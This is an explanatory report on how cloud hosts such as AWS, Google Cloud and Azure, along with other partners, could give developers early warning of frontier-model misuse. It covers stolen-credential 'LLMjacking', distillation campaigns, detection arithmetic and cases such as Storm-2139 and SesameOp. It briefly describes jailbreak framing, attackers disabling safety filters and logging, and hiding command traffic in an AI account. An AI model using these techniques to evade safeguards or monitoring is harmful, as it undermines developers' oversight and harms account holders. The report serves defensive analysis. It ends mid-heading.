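# How cloud providers and commercial partners can give early warning of frontier-model misuse

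## How frontier models are sold through cloud platforms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These *developers* sell access to their models over the internet and set a usage policy that customers must follow. Many customers never deal with a developer directly and instead reach the model through a *host*, a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure that already stores their data and runs their software. For example, a bank that wants Anthropic's Claude models can open an account with Anthropic, or it can turn on Claude in its existing AWS account and pay for it on the same monthly bill.

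Selling models through cloud platforms spreads the evidence of *misuse* across different companies. Misuse here means either use that breaks the usage policy and could cause serious harm, or any use through stolen or fraudulent accounts. The company that knows a customer's name and payment card may never see what that customer asks the model. Hosts and other business partners therefore sometimes see signs of misuse that the developer cannot, and could in principle warn the developer early. How much they see depends mostly on how the model reached the customer.

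Usage policies list forbidden outputs and activities, such as malware and fraud, and developers make them binding through contracts. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Klyman writes that the usual penalties are a cap on the number of queries or a ban on the account. Klyman also reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and that outsiders could not tell how much private contracts with cloud companies changed those policies. Developers and hosts have since published much more about how they divide responsibilities, but their contracts with each other are still mostly private.

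### One request, three routes

Take a small firm that sells accounting software. Its program sends Claude a supplier's contract and asks for a summary. The contract and the summary are the *content* of the request. The account that sent it, the time, the network address and the card that pays for it are *metadata*. *Telemetry* means the technical records that a platform collects about activity on its systems, for example an entry in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, showing that a certain account called a certain model at 3 a.m. (The two overlap: a time stamp in a log is both.)

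The firm can buy Claude in three ways, and the answers to some basic questions change each time.

| | Direct service | Host-run service | Marketplace service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's own API | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude in Microsoft Foundry |
| Who knows the customer | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft, which passes some details to Anthropic |
| Who handles the content | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic |
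| Who can suspend the customer | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic for Claude, Microsoft for the Azure account |

On the direct service, the request goes straight to Anthropic through its API, the interface by which one program calls another. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the model, and Anthropic may suspend them if it reasonably believes that they or their users are breaking the usage policy. One company therefore has the content, the metadata and the power to cut off access. But Anthropic's contract is with the accounting firm, not with the bookkeepers who use the firm's program. If one bookkeeper starts asking for phishing emails, Anthropic sees those prompts under the firm's account and may need the firm's help to identify who sent them.

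Developers screen this traffic with *classifiers*, smaller automated systems that label or block requests and outputs likely to be harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, someone who is refused break-in code might ask again for the code that a character types in a thriller. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, which is one reason to want warnings from outside the developer.

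*Retention* is the storage of content after the model has answered. If a company keeps a contract and the model's summary of it for 30 days, an investigator who becomes suspicious of the account in the third week can still read them. Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the company stores neither, so the investigator can't. Whoever holds stored content and controls access to it has *custody* of it.

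Now suppose the firm buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Anthropic delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into a "model deployment account". Each model developer has one such account in each AWS region, owned and operated by the Bedrock team. AWS's *Data protection* explains that developers cannot access these accounts, and therefore cannot access Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and completions. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* likewise says that its staff cannot access the machines on which the model runs. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organizations in regulated industries that need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

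AWS then enforces the rules. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules and the developer's. If the checks find a possible breach, AWS may email the account holder to ask for an explanation. It may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply. Anthropic wrote the policy for its own models, but it may learn of a breach only if AWS reports it.

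The separation between model developers and customer activity on AWS has not been complete. An April 2026 version of the AWS page allowed AWS to share anonymized classifier metrics with developers, but the newer version omits that sentence. Customers can request up to 5 million input tokens (word fragments) per minute without additional approval from Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic learns about the very largest users. For a time in 2026, customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their content to Anthropic, as InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now keeps that content itself.

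Google Cloud also runs Claude on its own platform, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* put it in the same class as Bedrock. In practice, though, Google Cloud separates the developer from customer traffic less strictly. For models that Google Cloud designates "Advanced AI", which include all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos (a sibling of Fable with fewer safeguards), both Google and the developer run automated tools over logged prompts and responses. So a developer may be able to analyze a customer's traffic on one host-run platform but not the same customer's traffic on another.

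In the marketplace route, by contrast, the accounting firm logs in through Microsoft, pays through the Azure Marketplace and sends its request to an Azure address, but Anthropic operates the model. This is how Claude is sold in Microsoft Foundry, Azure's catalog of AI models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions, one running on Azure's machines and the other on Anthropic's. In the Azure version, retained content stays in Azure storage, including anything Anthropic's safety systems flagged for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data go to Anthropic's systems. The Azure version offers only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so Fable and Mythos run on Anthropic's infrastructure.

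Microsoft handles the login, billing and the endpoint through which requests pass. It shares customers' contact information and usage volume with Anthropic, the model's developer. Each response also includes two identification numbers, one from each company's system. Anthropic presents these as a troubleshooting aid that lets support staff find the same request in both systems, but an investigator could also use them to match a suspicious prompt to an Azure account.

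Anthropic and Microsoft can each cut off a Foundry customer. Customers agree to Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic can stop serving them, and Microsoft controls the account they use to log in. It has been less clear what data each company retains. When Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, asked on Microsoft's support forum what Anthropic keeps from Foundry requests, a moderator answered that no single document fully described it and that the companies' commercial agreements might contain non-public provisions. Anthropic's newer documentation covers part of this. Microsoft offers zero data retention in Foundry, under which Anthropic keeps no prompts or completions once the request is complete.

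The cloud provider's name alone does not show which arrangement applies, because one provider can sell models in more than one way. AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, but it also sells a marketplace version that Anthropic operates. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles the identity and billing metadata for that version, and Anthropic handles the prompts and outputs. Two companies can therefore both use Claude on AWS while AWS handles the prompts and outputs of only one of them. Microsoft sells Claude as a marketplace service but runs OpenAI's models itself, in its Azure OpenAI Service. Checking a claim that "the cloud provider saw it" therefore starts with finding out which product the customer was using.

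### The other companies that may see something

Hosts are the largest *commercial partners*, meaning companies that do business with a developer and may see misuse of its models. There are many others. Klyman's list of firms that distribute models for developers includes the chipmaker Nvidia, the database companies Salesforce and Oracle, and the question-and-answer site Quora.

Anthropic forbids reselling access to its models without its approval, so an approved reseller could lose its contract and has some reason to report customers who misuse the models. Unapproved resellers are often the source of the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms, including one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. These services may also mix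 abusive traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so even a developer that can read every prompt has to separate the two.

Some companies build coding tools and other products on a frontier model. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, uses OpenAI's models, and Momentic, which tests other companies' software, runs Claude in Foundry. Such a company knows its own users, often by name, and can see what they were trying to do before its software turned that into a prompt. Neither the model's developer nor the cloud host necessarily gets that information.

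Clients hire security firms to watch networks and investigate break-ins, so these firms may find a stolen model key for sale, or malicious software that calls a model, without seeing the developer's traffic. They can then pass on an *indicator*, a specific sign of misuse such as the key itself, a network address or a recurring prompt pattern.

Early-access testers get a model before the public does, or a version the public never gets. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. The three big cloud hosts, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all Glasswing partners, so they are testers as well. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's top investors (Fortune, 2026). When a company with that many roles sends a warning, it matters which role the warning came from.

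### Four kinds of warning

A partner may *spot misuse under way* when it can see the account, the traffic or the victim and notices a real customer or intruder doing something wrong. For example, AWS's automated checks might flag a Bedrock account that is producing malware, and AWS might then tell Anthropic. Such reports are the main argument for using hosts as an early-warning system, because they draw on information that hosts have and developers lack. They are early only if they arrive before the developer would have noticed the misuse on its own.

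A partner may instead find a weakness by testing the model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers who were stress-testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, and Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, Fortune reported. The researchers found it through their own experiment, not by monitoring a customer's account. Such a warning can be very valuable because it may come before any harm is done. But it depends on skill and access to the model, so it shows little about what a host can learn from running a cloud. Anthropic later opened a reporting program on HackerOne, a site where outside researchers submit security flaws, to collect similar findings from people who don't run a cloud.

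A partner's information may also corroborate what the developer already suspects. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs in breach of the terms on which they were supplied. Anthropic traced each campaign through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, and in some cases through industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It credited those partners with helping to confirm who was behind the accounts, but not with first alerting it to the activity. Corroboration can give a developer grounds for a ban and may speed up its response, but it is weak evidence that a partner would have noticed the misuse first.

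Finally, a customer may *report as a victim*. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to notify it promptly if they believe that someone has compromised their account. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's platform contained a similar duty, so a report could reach the developer even when the host ran the model. The typical case is *stolen-credential use*, in which an intruder uses stolen keys to run a model on someone else's account, often to resell the access. The victim finds thousands of dollars of charges on its cloud bill for a model it hardly uses. Victims are well placed to know that the use was unauthorized, but they tend to find out after the charges have built up, and each knows about only one account out of what may be hundreds.

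Members of a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customers' login credentials that had leaked onto public sites, used them to get into AI services including Azure OpenAI, and resold the access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Microsoft discovered the breach in July 2024, according to the security news site teiss, and sued in December. In its *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the company asked the court to protect "itself, its customers, and the public". Microsoft was both the host of the misused service and an injured party, so the case could be classed as a host spotting misuse or as a victim reporting a theft.

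Microsoft had to show an injury to bring the lawsuit, but that does not establish how it found out about the misuse. If its own monitoring picked up the intruders, then a host detected misuse under way. If Microsoft investigated because a customer complained about a strange bill, then the case began with a victim, and Microsoft's view of its platform helped only afterwards. Which of these happened depends on what the first person to raise the alarm had observed.

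Who received the warning also matters. The intruders apparently also targeted Anthropic, AWS and Google Cloud, teiss reported, and the complaint describes one defendant's tool that used what appeared to be stolen Google keys. For those companies, a warning from Microsoft would have been an outside report of ongoing misuse, or corroboration if their own staff were already investigating. Microsoft's public account gives no date for when it told any of them, or OpenAI, whose image model the network had abused. If they first learned of the misuse from the lawsuit, the news was about five months old.

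## Why a cloud provider may notice misuse before the developer

Suppose the accounting firm buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and one of its programmers accidentally publishes an AWS access key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A thief copies the key, logs in from a country where the firm has no staff, lists the AI models that the account can use and starts sending Claude thousands of requests an hour. AWS, not Anthropic, runs the systems where this happens, and Anthropic may not even know that the firm is a customer.

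A host can therefore be the first company able to notice something wrong. Whether it does, and whether anyone benefits, depends on the kind of misuse and on what the host does with its records.

### What each company can see

The table compares a host and a developer when the host runs the model itself, as AWS does on Bedrock.

| | Host | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, address, card and billing history | Little, unless the host passes it on |
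| Credential events | Logins, new keys, keys that have leaked in public | Nothing |
| Network traffic | Addresses and volumes for the whole account | Nothing, except on its own API |
| Other workloads on the account | Servers, storage, new users, changed permissions | Nothing |
| Use of rival models | Calls to every model on the platform | Calls to its own models only |
| Content | Automated checks can read it, staff mostly cannot | Nothing on Bedrock, logged content for some models on Google Cloud |
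| One model's traffic across all platforms | Only the part on its own platform | Its own API and marketplace services, plus whatever hosts share |

In the marketplace route the developer handles the content instead, but the host still has the customer's account.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud companies collect, based on their privacy policies and conversations with them. The companies typically hold customers' names, phone numbers, bank or card details, tax numbers and sometimes government identity documents. They also record the network address, device and time of each visit. Customers can fake much of this information, but the hours of computer time on their bill are much harder to fake because the cloud company measures those itself.

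Bedrock customers must also fill in a form before they first use an Anthropic model, according to AWS. Even if the details on the form reach Anthropic, they may not help much in an investigation. When a large company submits the form from its main account, the approval covers every account beneath it, so the name on the form may belong to someone at head office who doesn't know about the account a thief is using.

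The host's clearest advantage is in spotting leaked credentials. AWS looks for customers' keys that have leaked into public places such as code repositories, so it may know about a leaked key before a thief uses it to prompt the model.

A thief may also do a lot on the account besides calling the model. In November 2025 Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an intruder who got into an AWS customer's account with keys left in public storage. The intruder planted code in one of the customer's functions to gain more privileges, moved through 19 identities on the account and used Bedrock's models at the customer's expense. A developer could at most have seen the requests to its own model, which might have looked like heavy use by the customer.

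The host can also see a customer move between competing models. AWS sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon through Bedrock, and Sysdig found in early cases that thieves of cloud credentials checked which model services an account could reach. If Claude refuses a request and the thief then tries an OpenAI model on Bedrock, AWS has a record of both calls, while Anthropic and OpenAI each have a record of at most one.

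Some cloud companies also track misuse outside their own platforms. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. But such information can come from security investigations, so it isn't necessarily a benefit of running a cloud.

### What Bedrock's design keeps from AWS

A company that runs a computer could in principle read whatever passes through it, but AWS says it designed Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock, to have "zero operator access", meaning that AWS staff have no technical means of reaching customer data. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that the machines lack the usual tools for remote login, so engineers can't log in and read customers' prompts. Engineers manage the machines through automated tools instead, and the machines accept only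 software with a valid signature.

Zero operator access keeps people from reading requests, but programs can still examine them. For example, AWS automatically checks images for child sexual abuse material and may store and review what it detects. It also makes exceptions for particular models. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days so that automated systems can search it for abuse, and AWS staff may review whatever a classifier flags. Some customers qualify for a temporary exemption. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags.

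How much AWS can see of the thief's activity depends partly on which model the thief uses. AWS will normally have the prompts for up to a month if the model is Fable 5, but its abuse checks normally keep no prompts for older Claude models. AWS's *Data retention* also describes a zero data retention setting for Bedrock.

None of this hides the metadata from AWS, which still has to know which account called which model, and how much, to send a bill.

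The customer may be able to see more than the host's staff can. *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide from the security company Red Canary last updated in 2025, explains which logs customers get from each of the big clouds. AWS's CloudTrail records administrative actions by default, but customers have to turn on more detailed logs. They can also have Bedrock save every prompt to their own storage. Google Cloud always logs administrative actions. Azure customers see little of how their accounts use OpenAI's models unless they put an extra gateway in front of the service. The host's internal records may be fuller than the logs customers get. But if the accounting firm never turned on prompt logging and the thief used an older model, the thief may have the only copy of the prompts.

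### A proposal to make cloud companies part of AI regulation

Governments already require banks to check who their customers are and to report suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could do something similar for AI, and propose four roles for them:

- As securers, cloud companies would protect models, training data and other secrets from theft.
- As record keepers, they would keep basic information about who uses how much computing power, so that investigators could trace an incident afterwards.
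- As verifiers, they would actively check customers' identities, and check that what customers do matches what they have reported.
- As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

The proposal covers AI companies that rent chips to train or run their own models. Heim and colleagues exclude ready-made model services, such as Claude on Bedrock, but add that the same roles could help there.

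I'ts a big difference in practice.

By one estimate, a training run big enough to meet the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order would need about 60,000 top-end chips for 90 days. Very few customers rent that much hardware, so billing records alone can narrow the search to a handful of them. Misuse of a finished model has no minimum size, since generating a phishing email takes no more computing power than generating a thank-you note.

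Heim and colleagues think a cloud company can easily suspend an account and can probably tell training a model apart from ordinary use of one. But it can't check the details of a customer's code or data without looking at them, which cloud companies normally promise not to do. A cloud company with close financial ties to a developer, such as Amazon with Anthropic, may also have an incentive to help that developer file false reports.

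### The argument in five premises

For a host's position to produce an early warning, five things have to be true:

1. Misuse leaves traces outside the content.
2. The host collects those traces and analyzes them.
3. The developer lacks them, or gets them later.
4. The host can recognize them as misuse of a model.
5. The host tells someone who can act in time.

The use of stolen credentials to access AI models, which security companies call LLMjacking, leaves many traces that a cloud provider could observe without reading a prompt. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of these break-ins, the intruders switched on AI services that the victim had never used. In one case, the intruders made more than 500,000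 model calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. One intruder repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts (accounts for programs, not people) while watching the cloud's billing page to see how much the victim owed.

Some signs of misuse are specific enough for a simple rule to detect. Bedrock API keys exist to call models, so Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* raises an alert when someone uses one to delete a safety filter or switch off the logging of model calls.

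A paying customer who breaks the usage policy may leave no such trace. If two students with ordinary university accounts each send Claude twenty questions on the same afternoon, one about dyes and the other about nerve agents, their metadata look the same.

Hosts need to collect most of this metadata anyway to bill customers and keep their machines running, but searching it for misuse is extra work. AWS does some of that work. When it finds a leaked key, it automatically attaches a "quarantine" policy that blocks certain actions. AWS created the first version in 2020, and Clark (2024) reported in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* that later versions blocked more actions.

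Mandiant's cases suggest that a lot of misuse still gets through. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total at some organizations before anyone cut off the intruders. Somebody must have recorded those calls to bill for them, but either the analysis came too late or nobody acted on an alert in time.

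Whether the developer has the same information as the cloud provider depends on how the customer bought the model. On Bedrock, the developer has much less, because AWS gives model developers no access to the logs.

Companies can also change what the developer sees, as AWS did for a time when Bedrock customers had to share their Fable 5 content with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* pointed out that the two companies described this arrangement differently. AWS wrote that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote that it would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Either way, the arrangement covered prompts and outputs, not login records or leaked-key alerts, so AWS would still have been better placed to spot a stolen key.

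Misuse is easy to recognize in some accounts and very hard to recognize in others. Red Canary advises that if a business doesn't use AI models, any call to one warrants an alert and will rarely be a false alarm. If the business uses models every day, a thief's calls are mixed in with thousands of legitimate ones. An investigator then has to rely on weaker clues, such as unfamiliar software or a long-lived key where the firm normally uses temporary ones.

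Even when metadata show that someone has stolen an account, they may not show what the thief is doing with it. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security firm Permiso, describes a campaign in which the firm captured full prompts and responses from hijacked Bedrock access. These quickly revealed that the attacker was running a sexual role-play service and using jailbreaks to get around the model's safeguards. From the metadata alone, the service could have been any popular chatbot. A developer would want to know about the jailbreaks as well as the theft.

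The last premise, that the host tells someone who can act in time, has the least public evidence. AWS's published process for leaked keys is quick, but it is aimed at the customer. After quarantining a key, AWS opens a support case, posts a notice on the customer's dashboard and emails the customer's security contact. The process has no step for telling the developer whose model the thief may be using.

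The customer is often the right one to tell, since it can delete the key. But someone has to read the email first, and the quarantine leaves the key partly working so that the customer's own programs don't suddenly stop. Intruders can act much faster than a customer reads email. The one Sysdig observed went from first entry to administrator privileges in under ten minutes, and Shivam (2026) reported a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. An email wouldn't have stopped those requests, but an automatic limit on the account might have.

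The developer can search its own API for the same prompts, warn other hosts and adjust its classifiers against a new jailbreak. These steps are useful even after the host has closed the stolen account, but the developer can take them only if the host passes on some indicators.

### When only the developer sees the pattern

A cloud provider's position helps most in detecting stolen keys, but the developer may be the only company that can recognize illicit distillation.

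Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that a distiller might send, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. Many honest customers send similar prompts. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. To detect this pattern, someone has to compare content across many accounts, which generally means storing some of it.

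Distillers can also spread their accounts across several routes to a model. Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different types and several routes to Claude, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognize the activity as a single campaign. Suppose a proxy service opens 300 accounts on Anthropic's API, 300 on AWS's Bedrock and 300 on Google Cloud, and each account sends 100 requests a day. No account stands out, and AWS receives only 30,000 of the 90,000 daily requests, scattered among those of its other customers. AWS cannot learn about the rest by itself.

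Anthropic may not see all of the activity either. It can see the 300 accounts on its own API and perhaps some of the traffic on Google Cloud, but it depends on AWS for information about Bedrock. It may still work out what is happening from the third of the accounts on its own API, because it knows which of its model's skills competitors would most like to copy and has built classifiers to look for attempts to extract them.

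In a case like this, the developer may be the one to give the cloud provider useful warning. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with cloud providers, other AI labs and the authorities. A cloud provider that receives a list of network addresses or payment details can check them against its own accounts, including accounts Anthropic has never been able to see.

Heim and colleagues discuss a similar problem with training runs, which a customer could split between several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. Banks call this "structuring" when someone breaks a large payment into small ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could exchange information while protecting customers' privacy and complying with competition law. A customer could split a few thousand prompts more quickly than a huge training run, and at almost no cost.

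### How much time a warning gains

A host can notice misuse first and still warn the developer too late. *Warning gain* measures the difference:

warning gain = time at which the developer would have detected the misuse alone − (time at which the host detected it + time for transfer and checking)

Suppose the host notices misuse on day 2, counting from when it started, and the developer would have noticed on day 9. If the host needs three days to confirm its suspicion and get the information to the developer in usable form, the warning arrives on day 5, four days before the developer would have noticed. If the host needs eight days, the warning arrives on day 10, a day after the developer would have found out anyway. In this example, the warning gains time only if the host takes less than a week to confirm its suspicion and inform the developer.

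Checking a warning and passing it to the developer can involve many small delays. An analyst at the host has to rule out an innocent explanation, a lawyer may have to approve the disclosure, and someone at the developer has to match the host's account number to traffic the developer can see. An automatic feed of stolen keys could skip most of these steps, but a report that a named customer seems to be planning a cyberattack probably could not.

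Warning gain is hard to measure in a real case because, once the warning arrives, nobody can observe when the developer would have noticed the misuse without it. One clue is whether the developer had already opened an investigation. A developer could also withhold some low-risk warnings from its detection team and measure how long the team takes to find the misuse. If the team never finds it, the gain has no fixed size, and it makes more sense to count the case as one the developer would have missed.

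A large gain doesn't necessarily mean that the warning prevented much harm. In the intrusion with 500,000 calls in about eight hours, if the developer had heard from the host on day 5 rather than finding out on day 9, the gain would have been four days, but all the calls would already have gone through. If the host had blocked the account after one hour, it would have prevented about 437,000 calls, assuming a steady rate. For fast thefts, the host's own response matters more than how quickly it tells the developer. For a distillation campaign that lasts weeks, four days could make a real difference.

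### The problem of false alarms

Checking alerts takes time mostly because many of them are wrong, even when they come from a detector that sounds very accurate.

Suppose a host has 1,000,000 accounts, and thieves or rule-breakers are misusing 100 of them. If its detector catches 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 90 misused accounts and 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than 1% of those 10,089 alerts would be correct.

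If each alert takes half an hour to check, checking all ten thousand takes about 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. If the host sends the alerts to the developer unchecked, nearly all the customers on the list will have done nothing wrong.

The host could add a second signal of the same quality, either from the developer or from a different team at the host, and act only when both signals flag an account. If the two signals' errors are independent, the second signal flags 90% of the 90 misused accounts, leaving 81, and 1% of the 9,999 false alarms, leaving about 100. About 45% of the remaining alerts are then real, and checking them takes about 90 hours. However, the host now misses 19 of the 100 misused accounts instead of 10.

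The improvement depends heavily on the errors being independent, and often they won't be. Suppose a shop launches a chatbot just before Christmas. The host's signal is a sudden rise in the shop's bill, and the developer's signal is a sudden rise in requests. Both flag the shop, for the same innocent reason. If the second signal repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 innocent accounts stay on the list:

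| | One signal | Two signals, independent errors | Two signals, half of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 45% | 1.6% |

A host and a developer that want to check each other's suspicions should look for different kinds of evidence, because a second signal adds nothing if it repeats every false alarm from the first. Two measures of traffic volume will often be wrong for the same reason, but a key found on GitHub and a classifier's alert about malware are unlikely to be.

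Heim and colleagues raise the same worry about classifying what customers run on rented chips. In one set of experiments, automated systems identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. A search for huge training runs can at least start from the few customers with enough chips.

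A host looking for stolen accounts can narrow its search too, though less sharply. Judging by Mandiant's cases, it could start with accounts that have just switched on an AI model for the first time. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 10,000 of the million accounts did so this month, and that 50 of the 100 misused accounts are among them. Run on those 10,000 accounts, the original detector would flag 45 misused accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so 31% of its alerts would be real without a second signal. This narrower search would miss the other 50 thefts, which were at firms that already used AI every day.

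## Cases in which an outside company noticed misuse

Amazon's June 2026 warning about Fable 5 came from testing the model rather than from seeing a customer misuse it. Cases in which an outsider noticed real misuse are harder to find, and most lack the dates needed to calculate a warning gain.

| Case | Who noticed | First sign | Kind of warning | Warning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139, July 2024 | Microsoft, as host | Customers' keys producing banned images | Misuse under way, or a victim's report | Not shown |
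| Bulk extraction from OpenAI, autumn 2024 | Microsoft, role unclear | Large amounts of data leaving through the API | Misuse under way | Not shown |
| SesameOp malware, July 2025 | Microsoft, as security firm | Odd files on a victim's computers | Misuse under way | Likely, size unknown |
| Stolen AI access, 2026 | Probably the victims | Probably sudden charges | Victim's report | Not shown |
| Propaganda in the Central African Republic, published 2026 | All Eyes on Wagner, a research project | A radio station's links to Russia | Misuse under way | Likely, size unknown |
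| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya, published 2026 | OpenAI, as rival developer | A repeat offender on OpenAI's own platform | Misuse under way | Likely, size unknown |

### Bulk extraction through OpenAI's API

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed these people might have links to DeepSeek, and Microsoft notified OpenAI. Bloomberg reported this in *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* on January 29, 2025, when both companies were still investigating. Of all the public cases, this one comes closest to what people hope cloud companies will do, which is to notice suspicious use of a model and tell the developer.

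The evidence is thin. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people who said the matter was confidential, and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", but did not say who had found them. Collecting a lot of output isn't necessarily a breach, since customers pay for output. Bloomberg's sources said only that the activity could violate OpenAI's terms or be a way around its limits on how much data a customer may obtain.

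It is also unclear how Microsoft saw the activity. OpenAI has the prompts, accounts and payment details for its own API. Microsoft may have seen the activity because OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers, or because some of the traffic went through Azure, where Microsoft sells the same models. In either case, running a cloud would have helped. But Microsoft's researchers may also have been following the group for other reasons, as a security firm without a cloud could have done.

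Neither company has published the dates that would show how much time Microsoft's warning gained OpenAI. If OpenAI noticed nothing until DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and people began asking how a little-known company had caught up, the warning would have gained between one and four months, less the time it took to check and pass on. If OpenAI's own team was already looking at the same accounts in October 2024, the gain might be zero.

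### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

Microsoft's public account of Storm-2139, the network that resold access to Azure OpenAI, doesn't make clear whether the company's own monitoring or a customer's complaint first revealed the misuse. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate illicit content, and learned only by investigating that thieves had taken the keys from public websites. If a customer had complained about a strange bill, Microsoft would probably have discovered the theft before the pictures. Microsoft's own content checks therefore seem more likely to have caught the misuse first, although a complaint about the pictures could have led to the same order of discovery.

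According to Sysdig, the first documented cases of people using stolen credentials to access AI models came out in mid-2024, so Microsoft found Storm-2139 at about the time the security industry was learning to look for such thefts.

In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images with its Azure version of DALL·E, OpenAI's model for generating images from text. Three other people also accessed the service unlawfully but do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms. Content checks would have missed those three, but a search for stolen keys might have found them.

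AWS also had some of the evidence, because the network's relay copied images to a computer at an AWS address in Virginia. AWS could in principle have seen the traffic, but a rented server that receives many pictures looks much like any other, and AWS could not see the stolen Azure keys that made this one suspicious.

The lawsuit produced more information. Microsoft reported that after a court let it seize a website the network depended on, suspected members emailed its lawyers to blame one another. One email described a service with more than 3,500 users. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

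Outsiders know far more about this case than about the DeepSeek one because of the court filings, but the filings are one side's allegations and mostly concern who did what. To show that Microsoft's detection gave an earlier warning, one would need to know when OpenAI heard about the misuse of DALL·E and whether it could have seen requests that Microsoft's computers handled. If it couldn't, Microsoft caught something that OpenAI would have missed altogether.

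### Malware that left messages in an OpenAI account

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates break-ins for clients, began examining a network that intruders had occupied for several months. While checking programs that had loaded unusual files, the team found malware that it named SesameOp. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) reports that the intruders left instructions in an OpenAI account, and that the malware collected them, carried them out and left the results in the same account.

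The malware used the OpenAI account only for storage and never called a model, so strictly speaking the intruders misused OpenAI's service and not its model. The case is still relevant here because an outside company, Microsoft, found the activity and shared its findings with OpenAI, which then identified and disabled the key and account that the intruders had apparently used.

OpenAI would have had trouble finding this misuse alone. The joint investigation confirmed that the account had made only limited API calls, and the malware encrypted its messages, so to OpenAI it was a nearly idle account storing unreadable text. Microsoft's team could see a program on a victim's computer contacting OpenAI for no good reason. Microsoft has since published a search that its security customers can run to list which programs on their network connect to OpenAI's API.

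OpenAI therefore probably learned of the misuse earlier than it otherwise would have, and possibly much earlier. How much earlier is unknown, because Microsoft's account does not date the message to OpenAI. The intruders spent months inside the network, but that doesn't help much in estimating the difference, since they may have started using the OpenAI account late in that period.

Microsoft's team found the files while helping a victim respond to a break-in, and a good team from another security firm could have found them too. Microsoft's cloud had little to do with the discovery. The SesameOp case is therefore evidence that commercial partners can give useful warnings, but it provides little evidence about whether cloud hosts can.

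### Stolen access and the victims' bills

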